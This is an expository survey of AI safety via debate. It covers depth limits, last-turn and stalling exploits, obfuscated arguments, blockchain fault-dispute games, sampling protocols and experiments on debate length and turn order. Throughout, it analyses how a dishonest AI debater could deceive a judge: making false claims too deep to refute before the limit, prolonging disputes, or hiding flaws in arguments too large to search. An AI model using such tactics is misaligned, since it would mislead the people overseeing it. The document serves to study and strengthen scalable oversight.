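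A program can also search further whenever a line passes through an interesting move, such as a capture. If every interesting move added a full extra level, the search might never end. Eppstein's notes describe a way to prevent this. The program counts each level as 24 units and subtracts 24 for every move, but adds back some units, always fewer than 24, when the move is interesting. A seven-level search starts with 168 units. If every move in a line adds back 12, the line runs for 14 levels. If every move adds back 23, it runs for 168 levels and then stops.

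### Stopping a debate only at settled claims

Irving and colleagues had something like quiescence in mind when they let a debate run until one side resigns. They rejected stopping when the judge feels able to decide. In their holiday example, the judge might feel sure of one destination and then, after the next remark about the passport, just as sure of the other. The judge's confidence at such a moment is about as unreliable as a piece count taken while a queen is under attack.

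Passing in a quiescence search means only that no capture would improve the position, and the player keeps the position's score, but a debater who resigns loses. A losing debater therefore has an incentive to keep talking unless the rules penalize continuing, as Barnes and Christiano proposed. If a dishonest player can always find another reply, which *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* treats as a serious possibility, a debate that ends only when someone resigns may never end.

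Irving and colleagues also proposed a test for whether debates are long enough. The designers ask the judge for an opinion after different statements and check whether it settles. Suppose the judge's confidence that Alice is right is 80%, 30%, 60%, 50% and 55% after five successive statements. Another statement would probably change little. If it is instead 80%, 20%, 80%, 20% and 80%, whoever speaks last wins, and debate isn't working by this test.

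This convergence test takes little effort and detects one kind of failure well, but a judge's opinion can be steady while the dispute is unresolved. A judge who can't count the primes among 64 numbers may stay at 50% from the first round to the last. A judge's opinion will also look settled if the judge finds a false claim plausible from the start and never hears a convincing objection.

A single large swing after the last statement is also hard to interpret, because it could come from a decisive refutation or from a lie that nobody had time to answer. Designers could adapt the two-ply extension by giving each side one more turn if the last statement changes the verdict, then having the judge decide again. Debaters who know this rule may save their boldest claim for the added turns, so designers might prefer to use these turns only for measurement. They would score the debate on the original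 verdict and record how often it stays the same after two more statements.

Measuring opinions only at the start and end of a debate doesn't show whether they have converged. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* asked human judges for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100 before and after three rounds. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so the debates helped overall, but these figures don't show whether judges were still changing their minds in the third round. Judges who were highly confident after the debate were more often right, so a low score could be a reason to grant more rounds, even if a high score isn't a good enough reason to stop.

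When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters with a weakened judge, the judge's verdicts held up best over training with three turns, less well with two and worst with one. Three turns with the weakened judge gave almost the same accuracy as two turns with a normal judge. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, a third turn showed no benefit. This fits the idea of giving extra turns only where a judge needs them.

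Selective extension can save a lot of a judge's time. Suppose nine debates in ten settle within four rounds and the tenth needs 20. Extending only the unsettled debates gives an average of 5.6 rounds instead of 20. But this assumes that debaters don't prolong disputes on purpose. A liar who would lose at round four gains from raising another objection, and objections don't run out the way pieces do in a sequence of captures. If losing debaters learn to keep disputes alive, every debate could run to 20 rounds.

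Extensions therefore need a cap, which is another depth limit. Suppose a debate has a budget of four rounds, and each round spent on a live dispute counts as only half a round. The debate can then last up to eight rounds. That would be enough to expose the false claim of 173 primes if the rules require equal halves, which takes six rounds, but not with the lopsided split that takes 63. A debater who can work this out will treat eight as the real limit. A higher cap still rules out some lies, and adds few rounds overall when most debates finish early, but it can't remove the incentive to go deeper.

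Eppstein's notes distinguish two reasons to search a position further: its score is probably wrong, or an error in that score would affect the choice of move. A judge weighing several independent points could use the second to refuse extra rounds on any point that wouldn't change the verdict. This would save few rounds in recursive debate under OpenAI's 2019 rules, because whoever wins the current round wins the whole game, so the claim in dispute always matters.

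Irving and colleagues had another suggestion for disputes that are too long. They imagined a debate of 100 statements about who wins a board game. Alice claims that the game will take more than 100 steps to resolve, and the debaters test this by playing it. Bob tries to win quickly and Alice tries to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the question was answerable. If not, Alice has shown that the result depends on lines of play too deep for the debate.

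Very long lines of play often don't matter in practice. Professional Go games rarely last more than 400 moves, although one can construct artificial games that last more than 10⁴⁷. Stopping only at settled claims lets debaters say honestly that a question is out of reach, but a dishonest debater who can stall for 100 moves can also use it to turn a certain loss into no answer.

### A system with a deep enough limit

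A cap does no harm if it is deep enough for every possible dispute. Some networks built on Ethereum rely on such a cap to protect their users' money. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and running large computations on it is expensive. A rollup is a separate network that processes transactions more cheaply and posts short summaries of the results to Ethereum. Someone could steal money by posting a false summary, so rollups such as Optimism allow challenges.

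Optimism's official specification, *Fault Dispute Game*, describes a challenge in which one side defends a claim about the rollup's state and the other disputes it. They narrow the disagreement by halves, first to a single block of transactions and then to a single instruction in the program that processes the block. Ethereum executes that instruction itself and compares the result with the disputed claim. This is much like halving a range of numbers until only one is left to test for primality, except that the judge is a machine instead of a human.

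Optimism's *Fault proofs reference* lists the standard settings, which individual networks can change:

| Setting | Standard value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | 73 | The level at which Ethereum executes one instruction |
| Split depth | 30 | The level at which the dispute moves from blocks to the instructions within one block |
| Clock | 3.5 days per side | The total time each side has for its moves |
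| Usual clock extension | 3 hours | The minimum time to answer a move |
| Extension when the dispute over instructions begins | 6 hours | Time to run the program and record its steps |
| Extension before the final step | 27 hours | Time to supply any large piece of data that the instruction needs |

Thirty halvings can pick out one block from about a billion. The dispute over instructions starts at the next level, and the 42 levels below that leave room for about 4 trillion instructions. The limit of 73 is public, but knowing it doesn't help a liar, because Ethereum can check the last level. The specification's argument that dishonest players have no incentive to take part uses backward induction. Dishonest players also risk losing a deposit.

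The rules prevent two problems that come up in debates between people. A liar can't use an uneven split to make the false part deeper, because the rules fix the midpoint at every step. A liar also can't describe the halfway state vaguely, because each claim is a 32-byte hash that in practice identifies one exact state of the machine, however large. Barnes and colleagues' example of a computation too large to describe in a debate transcript would therefore not be a problem here.

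Optimism's *The Game's Afoot*, a description of the design, explains that the system assumes a claim is true if nobody counters it. Without further protection, a player could still win by making a false claim when the other side had only minutes left to answer. The specification adds that each claim inherits its clock from the claim two levels above it, so an honest challenger sometimes takes over a clock that a malicious player has nearly used up. The clock extension deals with both cases by topping up the clock so that the next player has at least three hours.

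Nobody can use time extensions to stall indefinitely, because each move takes the dispute one level deeper and there are only 73 levels. Even if every move triggered the longest extension allowed at its level, the extensions would add only about ten days. Debate designers would like extra rounds to work this way, with a firm cap that still leaves enough room to answer everything.

These dispute games are part of working financial infrastructure. In July 2026, Optimism switched to using the results of a newer version for withdrawals. The games depend on honest challengers to watch for false claims and on a correct implementation of the machine that executes the last instruction. As safeguards, Optimism holds each result for another 3.5 days before treating it as final, and an official called the Guardian can blacklist individual games.

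### Why most questions have no last instruction

The dispute game works because both sides accept the same program, the program has a fixed sequence of steps, and Ethereum can execute any of them. Most questions put to a human judge have no such program. Two debaters arguing over Alaska and Bali may reach the question of whether a traveller would enjoy the heat, which they can't settle by executing an instruction.

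Irving and colleagues give several reasons why such questions are hard to break down. Many judgments combine different kinds of evidence, while a debate follows one line of argument at a time. A debater can summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, as the counts of primes do. It is less clear what to do when a study, an eyewitness and a general impression all bear on the same conclusion, because the debaters may agree on each item but disagree about its weight.

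The judge may also lack the concepts that an argument uses. If experts apply a concept by following a mechanical procedure, the judge can check whether they followed it correctly. But people often reason with concepts that nobody has turned into a procedure. A debater may also need a method of reasoning that the judge has never seen, and would first have to convince the judge that it is sound.

Even a question about a computation can be a poor fit if chance is involved. In a simulation with random noise, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the result is extremely unlikely. An opponent who narrows the dispute to one step will find nothing wrong with it. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make the steps checkable, but Irving and colleagues doubted that practical AI systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially when the simulated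 system is chaotic.

Mathematical proofs come closer to having a last instruction. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says it is wrong and names the lemma where the first mistake occurs, and Bob defends the lemma. They narrow the dispute to one inference, in which three statements they both accept are supposed to imply a fourth. The judge may not know what the technical words mean but can still see whether the fourth statement follows. Alice can't keep rejecting one step after another, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues still expected readers to feel uneasy about this procedure, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw, without the other debater pointing it out.

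## Claims that lie too deep and flaws that are too hard to find

In endgame exploitation, a false claim survives a debate because the rounds run out before the opponent can expose it. A false claim can also survive because the opponent knows that some part of it is false but can't tell which. More rounds fix the problem only when the opponent knows where to look, and can otherwise make it worse.

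### Two false claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* includes a dispute over a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code. One debater has written the change and the other reviews it:

1. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces through the function and says that the value is right.
2. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function. The coder cites the library's documentation.
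3. The reviewer says that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation. The judge looks up the version and sees who is right.

Suppose the depth limit is two. The debate then stops just after the coder has cited genuine documentation, so the coder looks right, even though the reviewer knew where the flaw was and needed one more round to show it.

Barnes and Christiano describe another kind of false claim. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be the product of two primes, though nobody has published the factors. The honest debater says that the number has factors, and supports this with a quick test that detects composite numbers without factoring them. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and supports this by claiming that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these two claims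 must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify a false one could also factor RSA-2048.

The smaller factor is below the square root of the number, which is roughly 2¹⁰²⁴, so about a thousand halvings would narrow the search to a single candidate that a computer could test by division. But even a debate with a thousand rounds to spare would fail, because the honest debater would have to guess the correct half nearly every time.

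Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. A few bad steps are enough to lead to a conclusion that both debaters know is false, and the argument is too large for either of them to find those steps by searching. The judge has trouble telling it apart from some honest arguments, which can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an honest argument must contain an error somewhere. In both debates, one side says a flaw is likely, the other says it is unlikely, and almost every step that anyone checks is correct.

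The researchers didn't think the RSA example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that testing for factors is much easier than finding them, so failing to find an error is weak evidence for the dishonest argument but strong evidence for the honest one. They were more worried about physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied and saw no obvious feature that distinguished the dishonest arguments from honest ones. In one honest argument tree, the two sides' probabilities for the claims at the bottom differed by at most four percentage points (100% against 96%), and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

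This evidence comes from a small group of people arguing about a few physics puzzles, and Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The honest debaters may also have missed shorter arguments for the right answer. Still, the evidence shows that people can make arguments with hard-to-find flaws in ordinary language, without cryptography.

### What a larger limit cures

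Raising the limit from two to three settles the dispute over the pull request, but it doesn't help with RSA-2048, and with some obfuscated arguments it helps the liar. Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe from formal logic in which each level doubles the number of claims but exactly one of them stays false. Suppose the opponent has to guess which claim to pursue, the judge rules correctly on the last one, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. With one level, the liar wins half the time. With ten levels, the last claim is true 1,023 times out of 1,024, so the judge correctly upholds it in almost every debate and the liar wins with a false answer.

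Experimenters could tell the two failures apart by letting debates on questions with known answers run past the limit. If false answers then start to lose, the limit was too low. If they don't, the experimenters could check whether the opponent picks false subclaims more often than chance.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if following a random path down through it would probably expose any fatal flaw. An argument can meet this condition by being small or by being robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. Later theorists have built protocols for both kinds of argument, and depth affects each kind differently.

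### Protocols for computations that both debaters can run

The PSPACE result depends on the honest debater having unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that requirement for a narrower set of questions. For those questions, the honest debater needs only a modest amount of computation beyond what solving the problem takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

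Their simplest protocol applies the halving procedure from the prime example to a computation with T steps, some of which may require human judgment. After about log₂ T rounds, or 20 for a million steps, one step is left and the judge checks it. The opponent can find the false half by running the computation again, so the liar can't hide a flaw. Everyone knows in advance how many rounds the debate needs.

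In another version, one debater writes out every step at once, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that place. A single exchange replaces the 20 rounds, so there is no depth left to exploit. But somebody has to write out the whole argument in a form a human could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats this as a serious loss for tasks such as the pull request, since the coder would need to document every part of the code thoroughly enough to answer any possible criticism in advance.

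Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for human judgments that vary from one occasion to the next. One debater estimates how likely people are to agree with a step, such as excluding a study from a review because its method is flawed. If the other debater objects, the judge polls people to test the estimate. The number of judgments needed depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in these probabilities, and doesn't grow with the length of the argument. But with the constants in the proof, it is about 20 million even when the answer's probability shifts by no more than the probabilities of the judgments do.

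Both debaters can know a debate's fixed length without this giving a liar any advantage. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves this for questions that a circuit of AND and OR gates can answer. One debater claims that the circuit outputs 0, and the other claims that it outputs 1. They start at the gate that gives the answer and move down one gate at a time. An AND gate outputs 0 only if at least one of its inputs is 0, so the debater claiming 0 points to an input that they say is 0. At an OR gate, the debater claiming 1 points to an input that they say is 1. An honest debater always has a correct input to point to, and the last move reaches a piece of the original data that the judge can look up. The number of moves equals the depth of the circuit, so a known limit does no harm if it is at least that large.

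They also show how to shorten a debate by having a debater write more. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge would have to read 1,001 bits after a debate that goes down gate by gate. If one debater instead writes out the value of every gate and the other points to an error, the judge reads about 23 bits. In general, if the judge reads only ℓ bits, the debate never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds. But these results assume debaters who can compute anything, so they don't help when neither side can find the flaw.

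### Putting probabilities on the parts of an argument

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* deals with flaws that are too hard to find by requiring less of the opponent. A prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each one is true and doesn't have to say which is false. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat this with that subclaim. She earns a reward if she correctly predicts which way Bob is wrong, measured against his own estimates in the next round or, in the last round, against human judgment.

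Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain one. Bob says that each range has a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't find a range where Bob is badly wrong. She now earns almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

Bob needs somewhat more computation than Alice to do this, and the guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. An honest Alice can count on a reward only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't greatly change the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of changing, where ρ is the limit on how much errors can grow. The researchers corrected this definition in July 2026 after finding an error in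 the original theorem. If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the protocol rejects them along with false arguments.

The average reward an honest prover can count on shrinks with depth, to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ after d levels. With ρ = 4, that is 1/256 for three levels and 1/4,096 for five. Bob has to keep his errors smaller than this reward, and the proof's bound on the computation he needs grows about 700-fold from three levels to five.

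The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round and are highest in the last one, where human judgment replaces Bob's estimates. If the debate stopped before that round, Bob could give false but mutually consistent probabilities at every level without penalty. The protocol therefore protects against obfuscated arguments, but Bob can exploit the endgame if the debate is cut short.

### Sampling a subclaim

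Li and colleagues replace Bob's probabilities with random sampling. Their protocol gives a guarantee for every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other one does. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, a number of levels d and a limit ρ on sensitivity. The debate then goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her answer into subclaims and marks each one true or false. Under the agreed rule, these marks must lead to her answer, or she loses.
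3. Bob calculates how sensitive the split is to errors. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses immediately.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice must now defend her mark for that subclaim, and they return to step 2.
5. After d levels, the judge answers the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her mark.

Suppose the claim is that most of the 99 published papers on a topic support some assumption, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so Alice has lied about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance (26%) of picking one she lied about. As the number of papers grows, this minimum chance approaches a quarter, because Alice counts two thirds of the papers in her favour and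 must have lied about at least a sixth of the total.

The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the answer must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all subclaims that meets this condition. In the example, any 17 of the 66 papers could overturn the answer, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. With very many papers, the total is close to 4. Bob picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total.

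| Alice's split | False subclaims needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree, majority decides | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, majority decides | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 steps of a proof must be correct | 1 | 99 | 1% |

If the limit is 4, only the first of these splits is allowed. Sensitivity falls as the evidence becomes more one-sided. If a share s of a large number of papers agrees, the sensitivity is s/(s − ½), which is 4 when two thirds agree, 3 when three quarters agree and 2 when they all agree.

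Many honest proofs would fail this test if they had to list all their steps at once. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring debaters to prove mathematical claims in a form that a program such as Lean can check, and using debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

### How depth weakens the search

The guarantee for the whole debate follows by repeating the argument about the papers. Suppose Alice's current claim is false. Her marks combine to give that false claim, so some of them must be wrong, and correcting the wrong ones would overturn it. By the definition of the weights, the wrongly marked subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, and all the subclaims together weigh at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrongly marked one with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend another false claim at the next level, where the same reasoning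 applies. After d levels, the chance that the judge faces a false claim and rejects it is at least

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ⁻ᵈ.

If Alice breaks a rule along the way, she loses sooner. An honest Alice never loses, provided that she can find a split below the limit at each level and answer all its subclaims correctly. One lost debate is therefore enough to show that something is wrong with her answer, and the debaters can repeat the debate until they are fairly sure of catching a lie. If p is the chance of catching it in one run, the chance of catching it at least once in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With ρ = 4 and 99 subclaims at each split, the numbers are:

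| Levels | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Claims at the bottom of the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 47 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 191 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | about 3,070 | about 9.5 billion |

Sampling takes far less judging time than checking the whole tree, but the time rises quickly with depth. Each run ends with one human judgment. If each judgment takes a minute, one question would take a judge a little over three hours with three levels and about 51 hours with five. These are worst cases, since a liar who gets more subclaims wrong than necessary is easier to catch. A designer could also train on a single run per question. The honest answer would then win every time, but a carefully built lie would win up to 63 times in 64 with three levels and 1,023 times in 1,024 with five, so the debater would have very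 little incentive to be honest.

No protocol can do much better under the same conditions. Li and colleagues prove that if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any procedure with an error rate of at most ε < 1/2 needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgments. For a 5% error rate and ρ = 4, that is 58 judgments with three levels and 922 with five. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and the checker can see the entire tree, because a checker that looks at only a few of the claims at the bottom will always rarely look at some set of claims that would reverse the answer if they were false.

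This lower bound assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different and that the checker learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. It also counts Bob's questions along with the judge's. If Bob could predict human verdicts well, he might search the tree privately and show the judge only the false claim he found. That would save human time, but Bob would still have to do the search.

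Depth therefore hinders an opponent much less if they can locate the flaw. In the dispute over 172 or 173 primes, each halving rests on two counts that must both be right, so the sensitivity is 2. An opponent who can count primes finds the false half every time and exposes the lie after six rounds. An opponent who chose halves at random would expose it in one debate out of 64. Adding a level means one more round for the first opponent but halves the second opponent's chance of success.

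The method in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) would suit a broad argument with few levels better than a deep one, because the amount of checking it needs also rises with depth. It uses one AI system instead of two and assumes that the answer stays the same even if a certain small fraction of the human judgments behind it are wrong. The number of judgments the checker needs is roughly inversely proportional to this fraction, multiplied by at most the number of levels. In a deep argument, the fraction becomes tiny. If each level is a majority vote with two thirds in favour, a liar has to change only a sixth of the subclaims at each level. With five levels, that is one in 7,776 of the judgments at the bottom.

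A low depth limit can even help against obfuscated arguments. Alice could repeatedly halve the set of possible factors of RSA-2048 with a sensitivity of only 2, so a sensitivity limit of 4 wouldn't stop her. But she would need about a thousand levels to reach claims that a judge could check, so a depth limit of ten would leave her far short. She would not have established her answer, although the protocol's guarantee would not apply.

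### If the judge can't check the last claim

All these protocols assume that the judge can settle whatever remains at the end. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a single human judgment must correctly answer every claim at the bottom of the tree. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge only has to check one step of a computation. This assumption rules out endgame exploitation, because no claim has a support depth greater than the limit. A designer can use the theorems to choose the limit for a question whose argument tree is known, but they don't show that an ordinary question has a tree of that depth.

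It is fairly easy to work out what happens to the sampling protocol if this assumption fails. Suppose the debate stops after k levels, at a claim that the judge can't reliably settle. Let a be the chance that the judge rejects such a claim when it is false, and b the chance that the judge rejects it when it is true. An honest Alice now loses with probability b. A dishonest Alice faces the judge with a false claim at least once in ρᵏ debates, so her chance of losing is higher than an honest debater's by at least

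(a − b)/ρᵏ.

If the judge is guessing, a and b are equal and the guarantee disappears. Repeating the debate many times wouldn't help, because there may be no difference between honest and dishonest debaters to detect. If the judge does somewhat better than guessing, there is a difference, but one lost debate no longer shows that Alice lied.

Wrong verdicts at the end of truncated debates could also do damage in training out of proportion to their number. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn the right answers from verdicts on debates of a fixed length. As in the other papers, that length is always enough for a competent judge to identify the truth. The paper then allows some verdicts to be wrong. For some problems where the best learner makes at most m mistakes with perfect verdicts, k wrong verdicts lead to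 a number of mistakes proportional to k × m. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the answers directly, k wrong ones add only about k mistakes plus a smaller term. These are worst-case problems, and the learners cooperate instead of competing, so the result shows only that such damage is possible.

The formula shows that raising the limit doesn't always help when judges can't settle the last claims. Suppose ρ is 4 and judges who stop after three levels reject 60% of false claims and 40% of true ones. A liar then loses at least 0.31 percentage points more often than an honest debater. If two more levels made the judges perfect, this guaranteed difference would fall to about 0.10 points. The extra levels cut Bob's chance of delivering a false claim to the judge by a factor of 16, so they increase the guaranteed difference only if a − b was below 1/16 with three levels, meaning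 the judges were doing little better than guessing.

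## What experiments show about debate length and the last turn

Experiments are needed to find out what debaters and judges do near the end of a debate, since theory can show only what a liar might gain there. Irving and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2018, using pictures of handwritten digits, when language models could not yet argue well enough to be worth testing.

### Moving last in the 2018 image game

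The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of the digits 0 to 9. Two debaters see an image that the judge can't see. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing single pixels, and the judge decides after seeing four, or six in a longer version. Neither debater can lie about a pixel, so the dishonest one can mislead only by choosing which pixels to show, as in Kovařík and Carey's model.

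The researchers trained the judge, a neural network, on randomly chosen pixels and then left it unchanged. It identified the digit correctly 48.2% of the time from four random pixels and 59.4% of the time from six. The debaters were not trained. They chose each move by tree search, simulating 10,000 continuations and using the judge to evaluate the outcome of each.

Irving and colleagues used two sets of rules. With precommitment, the liar names one wrong digit at the start, and the judge picks whichever of the two named digits looks more likely. Without it, the judge considers all ten digits and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one. The honest debater won this share of the games:

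| Pixels | Who moves last | Without precommitment | With precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Liar | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Honest debater | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Liar | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 81.5% | 90.4% |

Without precommitment, moving last raises a debater's win rate by 17.4 percentage points with four pixels and 14.1 with six. With precommitment, it adds about three points in both versions. The gap would shrink somewhat anyway, because the honest debater wins most games with precommitment and has less room to improve. But the liar's relative gain also falls. With four pixels, the liar wins about 1.6 times as often when moving last without precommitment (49.0% against 31.6%), but only 1.2 times as often with it (16.2% against 13.3%).

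A liar who hasn't committed to a false digit can change it during the debate. Suppose the image shows a 4 and the liar has been trying to make it look like a 9, but the first three pixels suggest a 7. The liar can use the last pixel to push the judge towards 7. A liar who had committed to 9 couldn't switch, and the honest debater would have known from the first move which digit to rule out. The uncommitted liar has the advantage even though the researchers counted a win for the committed liar if any of the nine possible lies would have worked.

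These figures measure the effect of turn order, not the effect of knowing the limit, because every debater knew how many pixels were left. Moving last would be useful even without that knowledge. The judge sees which pixels are showing but not the order in which they appeared, so the second debater can follow any plan that would have worked for the first by responding to each of the opponent's moves one turn late. The second debater can also use the extra information from the opponent's latest move.

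The honest debater won more often in longer games. Averaged over both turn orders, it won 59.7% of four-pixel games and 74.4% of six-pixel games without precommitment, and 85.2% and 88.9% with it. But the judge is also more accurate with six pixels than with four, so some of this improvement would have happened without any debate.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog. Debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal the pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right. This threat works only if Bob has a turn left. The researchers played informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they left formal experiments for later.

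### Early debates about texts

Later researchers mostly used reading comprehension tasks, in which the debaters have read a story or article and the judge hasn't. This gap stands in for AI systems knowing more than their supervisors.

In an early experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a passage to write one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). The arguments didn't help judges who had not read the whole passage. The same group then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

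In a two-turn debate, debaters can reply only in the last turn, so nobody can answer a misleading reply. Honest and dishonest replies may have cancelled each other out, or the judges may have gained little from either. A third turn might have helped to distinguish these explanations.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) let the judge decide when to end the debate. According to Kenton and colleagues, it found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 as the debater. Because the judges chose when to stop, it is hard to tell how a debate's length affected its result. Judges presumably continue longest when they are confused, so long debates could have worse results even if every extra round helped. Researchers would have to assign length at random to measure its effect.

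The three-round debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) were a clearer success. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports that AI judges were right 76% of the time when the debaters had been optimised to persuade, against 54% in tests without a debate. This comparison shows that the debate as a whole helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the third round. Some of the benefit came from quoting a text that the judge couldn't see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too.

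*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), a Google DeepMind study that shares several authors with the earlier one, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, science questions and images. Quanta Magazine describes debate as improving accuracy throughout, but the paper reports mixed results when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. Zachary Kenton, who co-led the study, told the magazine that the behaviour of language models "is susceptible to inconsequential features such as which debater had the last word." His remark is a reason to take turn order seriously with AI judges, though he doesn't give the direction or size of the bias.

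None of the debaters in these studies had learned from repeated wins and losses. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters to win debates about reading questions with two possible answers, giving them the wrong answer to defend half the time. Judges became more accurate as a result. If training had taught the debaters a decisive trick for the last turn, accuracy would probably have fallen. But accuracy could rise despite a modest increase in false closing claims if the debaters improved more at everything else.

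### What extra turns add

By 2026, Elasky and colleagues had directly compared debates of different lengths, testing five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each debate, one model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and both then argued in front of a weaker judge. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of the pairs. When the researchers removed the rebuttals and left only the opening statements, the judge reached the same verdict on 94–99% of the questions. For the other two pairs, debate made no difference at any length.

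The tasks probably explain much of this. A critic can show that a program is wrong by naming an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that input without further argument. Most of the critic's objections were close to checkable claims, so there was little left to settle in later rounds. For the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judges tended to summarise what the critic said without checking it.

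Both sides spoke at the same time, so neither had the last word, but each could make a final claim that the other couldn't answer. If these models tended to save false claims for the final speech, and the judge believed them, the rebuttals should have made the verdicts worse, but they didn't. This is fairly weak evidence against a spontaneous last-round effect, since false claims from the two sides could offset each other, and the experiment did not train the models to win.

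Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters, and a third turn helped only when they weakened the judge. They used mathematics problems, where a judge with enough time can redo the calculation.

Stopping early can also accompany better results. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 620 difficult questions on which two AI models disagreed and one was right. In the debate version, each model defended its first answer for exactly five turns. In the other version, the models looked for the source of their disagreement, could adopt each other's answer, and stopped when they agreed or after five turns. Weak AI judges were right 49.2% of the time after debate and 62.1% of the time after the alternative.

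The shorter conversations were probably not the main cause. When Jiang and colleagues had the two models write five turns of argument each without seeing the other's, judges were right 57.0% of the time, more often than when the models argued with each other for the same number of turns. With the cooperative method, the models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge almost always accepted their answer, even when it was wrong. The method assumes that the models want to find the truth. Debaters rewarded for winning would have no reason to agree, so a rule that ends the conversation on agreement would rarely take effect.

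Some of the most quoted findings on the number of rounds come from a different kind of debate, in which several models discuss a question and then vote. In a pilot with 50 graduate-level science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that most of the improvement came by the fourth round. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites one study in which rounds beyond the fourth made little difference and another in which more rounds reduced performance. No judge rewards these models for winning, so the results show when discussion stops being useful but provide little evidence about how many rounds it takes to expose a debater who is determined to deceive.

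### Speaking first and speaking last

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that the true side did better when it spoke first than when it spoke last, the opposite of what a strong last-word advantage would produce. They had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. Each side gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal, for six turns in total. The 369 human judges each read one debate. They identified the culprit 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second and so had the last turn.

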